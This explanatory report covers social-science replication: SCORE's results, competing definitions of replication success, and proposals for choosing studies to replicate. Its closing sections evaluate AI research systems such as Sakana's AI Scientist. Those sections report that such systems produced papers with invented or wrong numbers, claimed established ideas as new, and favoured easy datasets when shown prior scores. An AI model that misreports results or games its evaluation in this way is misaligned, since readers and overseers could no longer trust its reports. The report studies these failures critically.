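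A replication usually counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of papers replicated. About 40% showed no significant effect the second time, and about 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The reported 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 43.8% to 54.7%. The simple formula for a random sample, which treats every paper as a complete success or failure, gives a somewhat wider interval of 42% to 57%. Neither interval accounts for the bias that feasibility may have introduced.

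Some papers had several claims tested, and 55.1% of the 274 claims tested in all replicated. This differs from the percentage for papers because a paper with four tested claims counts four times here. In the percentage for papers, it counts once, with each claim contributing a quarter of a success or failure. That percentage is better for judging how often papers replicate, since claims from one paper often share the same data and methods and may succeed or fail together.

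In 80% of papers, the replication also found a smaller effect than the original. The researchers converted most results to correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, so that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

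### Thirteen definitions of success

The 49.3% success rate depends on how success is defined as well as on the sample. The researchers also applied twelve other definitions from the literature, and the share of papers that replicated successfully ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

The same replication can count as a success under one definition and a failure under another. The table applies six of the definitions to an imaginary pair of studies with SCORE's median figures. The original found a correlation of 0.25 in 206 people, and the replication found 0.10 in 545. A confidence interval here is the range of effect sizes that fit a study's data reasonably well.

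| What counts as success | SCORE papers that succeeded | The imaginary pair |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies' data together show a significant effect (meta-analysis) | 74.8% | Success |
| The replication does not rule out an effect that the original study had at least a one in three chance of detecting ("small telescopes") | 69.3% | Success |
| The new effect lies in the range expected from the original, allowing for chance in both studies (prediction interval) | 51.2% | Success, narrowly |
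| The replication is significant in the same direction | 49.3% | Success |
| The new effect lies in the original study's confidence interval | 38.6% | Failure, narrowly |
| The original effect lies in the replication's confidence interval | 28.6% | Failure |

Meta-analysis gives the highest rate because it counts the original result as part of the evidence. Every original result in SCORE was positive, so the combined data already include one result in favour of the claim. The confidence-interval definitions give low rates because they test whether the effect is the same size, so a replication can fail by finding a real effect that is smaller or larger. The last definition is especially strict when the replication is much bigger than the original, because a large study has a narrow confidence interval and the rough estimate from a small study will often fall outside it, even if both studies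 measured the same true effect.

Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to reporting the median of all thirteen measures, since they answer different questions. SCORE's teams preregistered their plans, set a significance threshold in advance and aimed for high statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists). In his view, these choices commit the project to testing whether researchers can make the original claim again by the original criterion. If the first team claimed that reminders raise exam scores because it found a significant rise, the second team should look for a significant rise too. If the first team also claimed a rise of four points, the second should check whether its own estimate is meaningfully different. Lakens regards the other eleven measures as legitimate statistics that rest on different assumptions about what a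 replication is for.

But a measure can suit the question and still give unreliable answers. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) found this in *Evaluation of replication success*, where they calculated how well several definitions of replication success perform at sample sizes typical of SCORE. They assumed that the original result was significant, as nearly all of SCORE's were, and varied the true effect. The significance test worked well for true correlations of 0.3 or more. For a correlation of 0.1, about the median in SCORE's replications, it needed a replication with more than 2,000 people, while SCORE's median was 556. They conclude that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a verdict.

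They prefer to combine the two studies into one estimate, correcting for the original having been selected because it was significant. For SCORE, the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. Depending on the method, between 59% and 81% of the pairs gave significant evidence of some effect. Not every method made the correction, so the higher figures call for caution. Still, the results suggest that a fair number of SCORE's failures involved effects that exist but are much smaller than originally reported.

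The choice of definition therefore depends on what the reader plans to do with the result. A psychologist who wants to know whether reminders have any effect can use the significance test or a corrected combination of both studies. A school system deciding whether reminders are worth their cost needs to know the size of the effect, so it may consider a drop from 0.25 to 0.10 a failure even if both results are significant.

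### What a failed replication means

The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the original paper. But if original studies exaggerate their effects, the true effects are smaller and the chance of detecting them is lower. With 556 people, a study of a true correlation of 0.10 finds a significant effect only about two thirds of the time, so about a third of such replications would fail even if the team did everything right.

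Suppose half of all original claims describe a real correlation of 0.10, the other half describe a correlation that doesn't exist, and each replication has 556 people. About 26% of the failed replications would then concern real effects, while only about 4% of the successful ones would concern false claims. Under these assumptions, a failed replication is weaker evidence against an effect than a successful one is for it.

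The second study may also differ from the first in an important way. The researchers' example is a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama to prompt responses. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice assumes something about why the original effect occurred, and if that assumption is wrong, the replication tests a different claim. Teams can also make mistakes when running a study.

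A successful replication also doesn't guarantee that the original finding is correct. If both studies used the same faulty questionnaire, for example, they may find the same misleading result.

### The objection about positive results

SCORE replicated only positive findings, and this alone would make the effects smaller on replication. If ten teams test the reminders from the first example and the true benefit is two points, some teams will by luck measure four points and others nothing. A replication project that picks only significant results will pick mostly the lucky teams, and its replications will on average find about two points, half the original effect, although nobody made a mistake. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

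SCORE's researchers accept that requiring claims to be positive lowered their success rate, and they tried to find out how much selection this rule had introduced. Coders extracted every main claim from 200 papers, whether or not the result was significant. Of the 3,066 claims, 2,747 (89.6%) were significant. The rule therefore excluded only about one claim in ten, so it can't have made SCORE's sample very different from the published literature. But the organisers chose these 200 papers partly because they looked feasible to repeat, so the exact percentage may not hold for all 3,900.

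This answer is useful for deciding how far to trust published positive claims, because journals had already done most of the selecting and readers see only what journals publish. It is less useful for judging how well social scientists do their work. If unsuccessful studies mostly stay unpublished, even careful research will produce a literature full of exaggerated effects, and a replication project can't show whether selection or bad practice caused the exaggeration.

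### The same data, analysed again

SCORE also re-ran original analyses and tried alternative ones. For the reproduction study, Miske and colleagues took a random sample of 600 papers and looked for the data. Only 144 papers (24%) had data available, even though the team wrote to authors when it found nothing online. For another 38, the team obtained the underlying sources and could rebuild the dataset from them. Analysts assessed 143 of these 182 papers. The numbers came out exactly as reported in 53.6% of the assessed papers and at least approximately in 73.5%, meaning within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value (the measure of statistical significance).

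Papers were much more likely to reproduce when their authors had shared both data and code. Of those papers, 77% reproduced exactly and 91% at least approximately, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). When analysts had to rebuild the dataset and write their own code, only about 11% reproduced exactly and 38% approximately. Many of those failures may reflect incomplete descriptions of the method rather than wrong results. But some authors make plain mistakes. Abel Brodeur, an economist whose Institute for Replication has checked 110 economics and political science papers, told Zimmer that some of the coding errors were "crazy".

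As with the replications, the sample did not stay random. Authors in political science shared data for 54% of papers and authors in education for 3%, so the 143 papers assessed overrepresent fields where data sharing is more common. Analysts confirmed, at least approximately, the results of 105 papers, which is 73.5% of those they assessed but only 17.5% of the 600. The 73.5% figure is a better guess at how often papers report their numbers correctly, while 17.5% is the share of papers whose numbers an outsider could confirm.

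*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* describes the robustness study, in which 457 analysts produced 504 new analyses of 100 papers. At least five analysts worked independently on each paper. Each saw the original article and its data, and chose the analysis they thought best. Of the new analyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect, and 2% found the opposite effect. The effect sizes varied more. Only 34% were within 0.05 of the original on a standard scale called Cohen's *d*, and 57% were within 0.20.

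The analysts unanimously reached the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 papers, and more than half of them did so for 80. Analysts who rated their own statistical skill highly were no more likely to match the original result. Experiments were more robust than observational studies, perhaps because they leave fewer choices to the analyst.

The robustness figures are probably somewhat too favourable for the literature as a whole, because the organisers could include only papers with obtainable data and dropped any whose original analysis they had tried and failed to reproduce. Seeing the original article may also have influenced analysts to use similar methods, though some may have wanted to find something new. The reproduction, robustness and replication studies covered different sets of papers, so multiplying their success rates would not give the share of papers that would pass all three.

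### What follows for the unchecked papers

The replications give a reasonable estimate for positive, quantitative claims in prominent social science journals from 2009 to 2018. Roughly half would replicate by the significance criterion. If the 164 papers are typical, about 1,900 of the 3,736 papers that nobody replicated would fail. Choosing papers that were feasible to replicate may have biased the sample, so this number could be off by several hundred in either direction, but only an extreme bias could produce these results if nearly every paper would replicate. The earlier projects make such a bias less likely, since they chose their studies differently and also found that many failed.

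The estimate does not extend to qualitative research, null results or less prominent journals, which SCORE left out. It may also be out of date, because the share of the 62 journals that required authors to share their data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025. Miske and colleagues found that papers in journals with such rules reproduced more often, but could not show that the rules were the cause.

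A reader learns little about any one of the 3,736 papers that teams did not try to replicate, except that its chance of replicating is about even. The differences between disciplines were no larger than chance could produce, and the year of publication made no significant difference. SCORE's software could not reliably predict which papers would replicate. A reader learns more about the 164 papers that teams did try to replicate, but the effect may still exist after a failed replication, with a probability of about one in four under the assumptions of the earlier example.

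## Proposals for choosing which findings to replicate

SCORE's organisers wanted to know how much of a literature would hold up, so they drew papers as randomly as they could. A health ministry about to change a treatment, or a funder worried about careless laboratories, would check different papers. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a guide for researchers, therefore advises replicators to start from their goal. Several researchers have proposed more exact rules.

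### Waiting until a finding attracts interest

One proposal is to publish findings first and replicate only those that other researchers turn out to care about. The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer tested it in 2020 on a simulated scientific community, and Lewandowsky's *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less* describes the test. In each run, the community carries out 100 experiments, about nine of which look for an effect that exists. An experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so each run produces about seven true positives and between four and five false ones.

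Lewandowsky and Oberauer simulated two policies. Under the first, researchers repeat every positive result before publishing it, which takes about 12 more experiments. Under the second, they publish all the positive results and the community repeats only the interesting ones. The simulation gave each finding a random number of citations, following the real distribution for psychology papers, and treated roughly the top tenth as interesting. Both policies established the same number of true and interesting effects, but the first took about ten more experiments than the second, or 10% of the total effort. The extra effort grew to nearly 40% when a perfect theory guided the search, because more results were then positive and needed repeating.

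Almost every replicated finding was true, because a false one would have to pass two tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. But publishing first leaves most positive results unreplicated, and 39% of the initial positive results are false here. Lewandowsky and Oberauer also modeled careless research by raising the false-alarm rate to 20%, which made 72% of the initial positive results false. If the replicators were equally careless, 39% of the confirmed results would be false too. Publishing first still required fewer experiments than replicating before publication.

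In this simulation, interest is a good filter for findings that matter to other researchers, but not for true ones, because citations had no connection with truth. Errors in the findings it leaves out can still do harm, because a doctor may act on a trial that few researchers cite, and anyone who combines all the studies of a treatment will include the obscure ones.

The simulated community also has unlimited attention. If the literature grows tenfold, the top tenth does too, and the replicators keep up. Suppose instead that a field's laboratories can replicate only 100 findings a year. If the field publishes 1,000 positive findings a year, 100 of them interesting, the laboratories can replicate every interesting one. If it publishes 10,000, with the same share of them interesting, they can replicate only a tenth of the interesting ones, and someone has to read far more papers to find them.

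Lewandowsky and Oberauer considered the extra work for referees and editors. They allowed 16 hours per paper, or 188 hours for the roughly 12 positive results, and judged this to be less work than ten replications. That is true only if a replication takes more than about 19 hours. Replicating most psychology experiments takes longer than that, but replicating one that runs entirely on a computer may not.

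Lewandowsky and Oberauer also proposed labelling unreplicated papers as provisional. Under this plan, as Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) describe it in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, a paper that replicated would become permanent and its replicators would become co-authors, while a paper that failed to replicate would be withdrawn. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has adopted a milder version, in which it gives a badge to articles that others have reproduced and publishes the reports beside the originals. Lewandowsky and Oberauer also wanted to ban citations of provisional papers for perhaps a year, which would remove the signal of interest that their simulation relies on.

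### When most hypotheses are false

McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, are less optimistic about what replication can achieve. In their mathematical model, a claim's tally is the number of published positive results minus the number of published negative ones. They found that how likely a claim with a given tally is to be true depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and the *base rate*, the share of new hypotheses that are true.

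By Bayes' rule, each positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the chance of detecting a real effect divided by the chance of a false alarm. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the odds grow 16-fold each time. If one new hypothesis in ten is true, a claim is 64% likely to be true after one positive result and 97% likely after two. McElreath and Smaldino also considered a field where only one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, the detection rate is 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 10%. In that field, a claim would be only 56% likely to be true after four positive results in a row.

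Replicating more often had little effect on how far readers could trust a claim with a given tally, but more claims reached a high tally. Directing replications at promising but uncertain claims likewise helped researchers confirm more of the true claims, but did not make a confirmed claim more likely to be true. So a field that tests mostly bad ideas cannot compensate by choosing carefully which findings to replicate.

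In the model, if one hypothesis in 1,000 is true and researchers publish every result, about 95% of first results are negative, and replicators who choose at random spend most of their effort repeating them. McElreath and Smaldino conclude that leaving many new negative results unpublished can be useful, although they acknowledge that their model leaves out the effort wasted when other teams unknowingly repeat the same failure. Hiding failed replications, however, makes the published record less reliable.

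### Ranking claims by value and uncertainty

Citations measure how much researchers care about a claim, but not how much they still have to learn about it. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, combine the two. They define the usefulness of a claim as its value multiplied by how certain people are about it. A replication makes the claim more useful by reducing uncertainty, and the most it could add is the

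replication value = value × uncertainty

Value here means how important it is to know whether the claim is true. Uncertainty is 0 when people are sure either way and 1 when they think the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Replication value is therefore low for a famous claim that almost everyone disbelieves, and also for an uncertain claim that is unimportant.

Real replications never remove all uncertainty, so the formula overstates what they achieve. Isager and colleagues therefore use it only to rank claims, and cannot say whether one is twice as worth replicating as another. Even the ranking may be wrong if replications reduce uncertainty more for some kinds of claims than for others. Cost also matters because two cheap replications may achieve more than one expensive one.

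Researchers already reason roughly like this. Isager examined 85 replication reports, 68 of which explained the choice of study. Of those 68, 52 mentioned the value of the topic, 51 mentioned uncertainty, and 16 mentioned the replicators' own research interests. Only four mentioned cost or feasibility, though both probably limited the choice in every case. A later survey, *The process of replication target selection in psychology*, found much the same considerations: interest, doubt, impact, methodology and feasibility.

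To turn the idea into a number, Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, use citations to measure value and sample size to measure uncertainty:

replication value ≈ citations / (age in years + 1) × 1 / √(sample size)

Suppose a four-year-old paper has 100 citations and a sample of 100 people. Its score is 100/5 × 1/10 = 2. Another paper of the same age has 200 citations and a sample of 1,600, so its score is 200/5 × 1/40 = 1. The first paper ranks higher, although researchers cite it half as often, because its smaller sample leaves more doubt.

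These measures are easy to collect but crude. A bad questionnaire still looks reliable if 10,000 people filled it in, and citations are a poor measure of a paper's influence on doctors or governments. A new paper that nobody has cited scores zero, however dangerous its errors might be. Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens recommend using the formula only to draw up a shortlist for people to examine closely, and they want more evidence that it works before anyone relies on it. In their preliminary data, studies that researchers had chosen to replicate tended to score highly. This suggests that the formula matches researchers' existing choices, whether or not those choices are good.

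### Auditing laboratories at random

The proposals above all try to pick the right findings to replicate. Barnett and colleagues, whose simulation of random audits was discussed earlier, wanted instead to change how laboratories behave. Their auditors would spend about a month checking every ten papers, without repeating experiments, for problems such as design flaws, contaminated cell lines, or outcomes that researchers switched after seeing the data. Auditing 1.94% of the papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would cost an estimated $15.9 million a year.

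In the simulation, putting less effort into each study lets a laboratory publish more, and so spread its habits, but it also causes more false alarms, which range from 5% at the starting level of effort to 67% at the lowest. The success of the audits depended heavily on how laboratories reacted to them:

| Change to the simulation, auditing about 1.35% of papers | Runs in which standards did not collapse |
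|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Auditors never close a laboratory | 90% |
| Audited and related laboratories improve only slightly | 100% |
| Audited and related laboratories improve twice as much | 9% |
| Only the audited laboratory improves | 5% |
| No laboratory improves | 0.4% |
| Laboratories start with a false-alarm rate of about 7% | 0% |

Audits could work without closing bad laboratories, but they were almost useless if they changed nobody's behaviour. Large improvements could also backfire, because laboratories that became much more careful published less and lost out to careless rivals. The last row is the most worrying, since Barnett and colleagues accept that real standards may already be too low for such a small programme to work.

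These runs assumed that auditors knew which findings were false. In a separate run, auditors could see only mistakes in the papers, and the number of false positives still fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the earlier model that Barnett and colleagues had adapted, and found a coding error that did not change the original conclusions. In that earlier model, randomly replicating single papers and severely punishing scientists whose papers failed to replicate had not stopped the decline. Barnett and colleagues think their audits did better because they covered a laboratory's whole record and also influenced related laboratories.

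### Choosing the findings most likely to fail

Replicators could find more errors if they knew in advance which papers were likely to fail. SCORE asked hundreds of experts to predict this, and according to Zimmer, they were right about three quarters of the time on 132 replications. The project's software did worse. Brian Nosek told Zimmer that the software was picking up some kind of signal but would have to become far more accurate before anyone could use it on its own.

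Another way to collect forecasts is a *prediction market*, in which people bet on whether a study will replicate and the final price serves as the estimated probability. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) used these prices to choose which studies to replicate. The researchers gave 162 social scientists the equivalent of $50 each to trade on 41 online experiments from a leading journal, then replicated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17.

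The random choices gave traders a reason to take every study seriously. A bet can be settled only if the study is repeated, so traders would otherwise have ignored the studies in the middle. The organisers increased the payoffs proportionally to make up for the low chance that any one of these would be chosen.

Of the 12 studies that traders rated most likely to replicate, ten did (83%), compared with four of the 12 they rated least likely (33%). Both figures are imprecise because there were so few studies, and Holzmeister and colleagues describe the evidence for a difference as only suggestive.

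Even a weak forecast saves a lot of work. Suppose half the papers in a field would fail to replicate, and experts are right 75% of the time about good and bad papers alike. A hundred replications of randomly chosen papers would find about 50 failures, while a hundred replications of papers the experts doubt would find about 75. The relative advantage is larger when bad papers are rare. If only 5% would fail and the experts were just as accurate, a hundred random replications would find about five failures and a hundred targeted ones about 14. But most of the doubted papers would be sound, so a forecast of failure alone is no reason to reject a paper.

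Forecasts can also help with studies that nobody can repeat. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, which describes the repliCATS procedure for collecting expert judgements, gives historical studies as an example. For studies that can be repeated, the best ones to choose are not always those forecast as most likely to fail. Under Isager's definition of uncertainty, replicating a study with a 50% chance of success would teach us more than replicating an equally important one with a 20% chance. The market's organisers did not select most of the studies with forecasts near 50%, because they wanted to test the forecasts.

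### Asking people to explain AI-assisted research

In October 2026, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield proposed testing people's understanding of research instead of checking its findings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that staff at AI companies may approve work by AI systems that no human has understood. An auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it for up to about 90 minutes. Those people could use AI tools to display the work but not to answer the questions. No one person would have to know everything, but someone on the team should be able to explain each important part. If nobody can explain a part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

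Public data offer some support for this concern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found that human reviewers in open-source AI projects made far fewer comments per line of code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. For code with signs of AI use, the rate fell to 36% of its earlier level. It also fell by more than half for other code, so AI authorship of the code under review cannot be the whole explanation.

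Auditors would choose some work at random and some because it is important or new, or because it shows warning signs such as very little human review. During preparation they could drop a targeted audit if the risk seemed low, but they would have to carry out every audit chosen at random. They would report the two groups separately. Otherwise, a rise in failures might mean only that the auditors had become better at spotting trouble.

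The random audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of the work would fail, one random audit misses the problem 75% of the time. The chance that 17 independent audits all miss it is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%, which gives the 99% chance of detection mentioned earlier. Sixteen audits fall just short of 99%. If only 5% of the work would fail, the same assurance takes 90 random audits, so targeting matters more when failures are rare. If warning signs were as informative as the expert forecasts in the earlier example, about 14% of the targeted work would fail, and 32 audits would be enough.

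Finding one failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. One failure in 17 random audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 29%. That result would justify a closer look, but not a claim about the whole company.

No company has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They designed the method for AI companies, but a journal could question the people behind an AI-authored paper in much the same way. That would test whether anyone can answer for the paper, but not whether it is right, because a team can thoroughly understand an experiment whose result arose by chance.

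### Matching the method to the purpose

None of these methods serves all three purposes of a sample equally well:

| Method | Estimating an overall rate | Catching important errors | Deterring careless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate what attracts interest | No | Yes, if replicators can keep up | Weak for papers that authors expect few people to read |
| Rank by value and uncertainty | No | Yes | Weak for papers with low scores |
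| Audit laboratories at random | Only for established laboratories | A few | Yes, if audits change behaviour |
| Choose likely failures | Only with random checks added | Yes, if forecasts are informative | Strongest for work that looks doubtful |
| Comprehension audits | Only from the random part, and only for understanding | Indirectly | Yes, if failing has consequences |

Researchers who want an overall replication rate should list the eligible studies and pick from them at random, as *Proposal of a Selection Protocol for Replication of Studies* recommends for sports science. Selecting studies by how much people trust them can skew the estimate. In the decision market, the success rate was 33% for the 12 least trusted experiments and 83% for the 12 most trusted. The combined rate of 54% (14 successes in 26 replications) is not a fair estimate for all 41 experiments either, because it includes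 every study at the extremes but only two of the 17 in the middle.

The usual correction weights each study by one divided by its chance of selection. Once trading had ended, the 24 studies at the extremes were certain to be chosen, so each counts once. Each of the other 17 had a 2 in 17 chance, so the two that were chosen count 8.5 times each. Both failed to replicate. The corrected estimate is therefore 14 successes among 41 experiments, or 34%.

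That estimate is extremely fragile because two studies represent 17. The estimate would have been 55% if one of the two had replicated and 76% if both had. A larger random portion would make it more stable. With no random portion, the middle studies could not have been selected, and no weighting could have made up for their absence.

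## The AI Scientist: three workshop submissions and the outside checks that followed

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, was one of the first AI systems to take research from an idea to a finished paper. Its makers later sent three of its papers to human reviewers. Outsiders have also run the software, read what it wrote and tested it on tasks with hidden traps.

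The system works on machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, because experiments in that field usually run entirely on a computer. It sends a long series of prompts to language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and passes the output of each stage on to the next. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe two versions in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*.

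### From idea to paper

In the 2024 version, a person first supplies working code that trains a simple model. A language model proposes changes to test and gives each idea a title, an experimental plan and scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and discards ideas that look too similar to published work. A coding assistant called Aider then edits the code and runs up to five experiments, retrying any that crash up to four times. Finally, the system uses its notes on the results to fill in a conference paper template section by section and searches for papers to cite.

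Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), the same team listed in a different order, give more detail in a longer version of the article, also titled *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. They ran the 2024 system on three topics with four language models. Of 616 ideas, 269 (44%) became complete papers. The team examined one of these papers closely. Its main results matched the experiment logs exactly, but it named the wrong graphics chips and called one result an improvement when it was 3.3% worse. The code also had a subtle error in one part of the new method.

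The later version needs no starting code. It works through four stages: building a prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. At every stage it tries many versions of the code, each fixing or improving an earlier one. A language model picks the best version to carry forward, and another model checks the graphs for problems such as missing labels. A paper takes from several hours to 15. Jeff Clune, who led the research, put the cost at around $140 in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

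The later version also reruns some experiments with different random seeds, and its makers call these reruns replications. The reruns show how much a result depends on chance, but they can't expose a bug because they all use the same code.

### The workshop test

For the peer-review test, the team chose a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, welcomes negative results. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The organisers agreed to the test in advance. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated.

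The later version of the system generated 161 ideas, and the team pursued three. For those three, the system attempted experiments 30 times and produced 37 write-ups, and the team kept one attempt and one write-up for each idea. Nobody edited the papers, but the team checked that each idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and tested what it was supposed to, and that the manuscript had no obvious formatting faults.

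One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but the team withdrew all three, as it had planned from the start, because it did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for such work. The team judged that one paper was good enough for the workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

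The successful paper tested whether neural networks get better at solving unfamiliar arithmetic expressions when training penalises large jumps between their representations of one symbol and the next. The penalty did not improve performance and sometimes worsened it. But when the team read the code, it found that about 57% of the test expressions also appeared in the training data, because the system had generated both sets at random without checking for duplicates.

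A network can answer from memory a question it has already seen, so more than half of the test did not measure accuracy on new expressions. If the penalty had raised that accuracy by ten points and left accuracy on familiar expressions unchanged, the overall score would have risen by only about four points. The negative result may still be right, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looked.

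The paper also credited a 2016 textbook with inventing the LSTM, the type of network it used, although the LSTM dates from 1997. Its description of the penalty could mislead readers about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and one reviewer's summary names the wrong part. A second reviewer recommended acceptance but chose a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. Neither review mentions the duplicated data. Yamada and colleagues advise readers to treat the system's papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their content at face value.

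Acceptance was therefore no substitute for replication. The reviewers judged whether the question was interesting and whether the paper's evidence seemed to support the answer. To replicate the finding, someone would have to generate new expressions, keep the training and test sets apart, retrain the networks and see whether the penalty still failed to help.

Three papers are also too few to show how often the system gets things wrong. Even if the team had picked them at random, one acceptance in three would be compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Ordinary papers could easily have had the same result. If three submissions each have a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one will be accepted 97% of the time, and at most one 22% of the time. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could match the result.

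The team's selection makes an estimate even harder. People had removed attempts with broken code or a mismatch between the idea and the experiment, so the three papers probably had fewer errors than the rest. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with many others. That is a good answer to whether the system can write an acceptable paper at all, but a reader faced with all 37 write-ups would still have to work out which ones to trust.

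Other companies have reported similar successes with more human help. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute. Yamada and colleagues object that people wrote or edited parts of Carl's papers and that the papers went to a track with lower standards.

### The automated reviewer

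Sakana's team also built an automated LLM reviewer that grades each finished paper. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and combine them into a decision. LLM reviewers also assessed submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI authors.

The team tested its reviewer on human-written papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing would give about 50%. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training.

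For a human comparison, the team used an experiment from 2021, when NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. If one committee's decisions count as correct, the other's balanced accuracy was also 66%. But the two kinds of reviewer made opposite mistakes:

| | Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers that it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
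| Share of rejected papers that it also rejected | 83% | 48% |

The automated reviewer passed about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, only about 43% of the papers the reviewer passed would be ones the conference had accepted, compared with about 57% for a second human committee. This comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences. The accepted ICLR papers were also final versions, which authors may have improved after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions.

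One sentence in the prompt can change the reviewer's standards. In a separate test, the team told the reviewer to reject papers when uncertain. It then accepted 18% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, down from 45%, but rejected 41% of those ICLR had accepted, up from 15%. With its usual prompt, the reviewer rejected all three workshop papers. After the team adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. Picking one of the three at random would have matched the human reviewers' choice a third of the time.

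The automated reviewer reads only the text of a paper. It does not see the figures, search the literature, or open the code and logs. The team wanted it to work as a human referee usually does, but as a result it could not discover the duplicated test data.

The same limitation affects the evidence that the AI Scientist is improving. Lu and colleagues found that newer language models and longer searches led to higher scores from the automated reviewer. The comparison of language models used only three to six papers per model, and a paper can score higher because it is better written, even if its results are no more reliable.

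### Checking everything the system finished

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, avoided hand-picking by examining every paper from their own trial of the AI Scientist's 2024 version. They ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, such as software that suggests films. The system proposed ten ideas, and the researchers supplied two more as examples.

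The system labelled all 12 ideas as new, although several were established techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same setting throughout. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, but did not discuss the program's increased memory use. The seven papers cost $42 in total, and each took about three and a half hours of human work.

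Beel and colleagues also tried the reviewer that came with this version. It rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious faults. It then rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although human reviewers had accepted five of them. Similarly, in a test by Yamada and colleagues, a reviewer running on GPT-4o rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. The reviewer's strictness depends heavily on the model behind it, since it rejected nearly everything with GPT-4o but accepted too much with o4-mini.

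In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan repeated the study at the same university, Siegen in Germany, with the same topic, film ratings and language model. Three of eight experiments failed. All five ideas the system generated were already known, but it marked four as new. Papoyan read the five finished papers in full and found that none tested whether its improvements could be due to chance or cited anything published after 2019.

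Across the two studies, eight of 20 experiments failed, so the first result was probably not just bad luck. But both studies used one small dataset and a similar starting program, so they are weak evidence of how the system would perform on another topic. Even on this topic, four faulty papers out of seven is compatible with a true fault rate between 18% and 90%. Papoyan's papers can't narrow that range much, because the check on their numbers mainly compared the abstracts with the tables, and a paper with invented numbers in both places could pass.

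### Four traps

Luo and colleagues looked at what happened before the papers were complete. They tested Agent Laboratory, a system from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University, and the later version of the AI Scientist. They invented a task to make sure the language models had never seen it. A program was given a row of coloured shapes and had to predict whether the row obeyed a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

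First the researchers offered the systems 20 datasets of varying difficulty under meaningless names and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist spread its choices fairly evenly across difficulty levels, but when the researchers also showed it the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. Testing a method on easy datasets may make it look better than it is.

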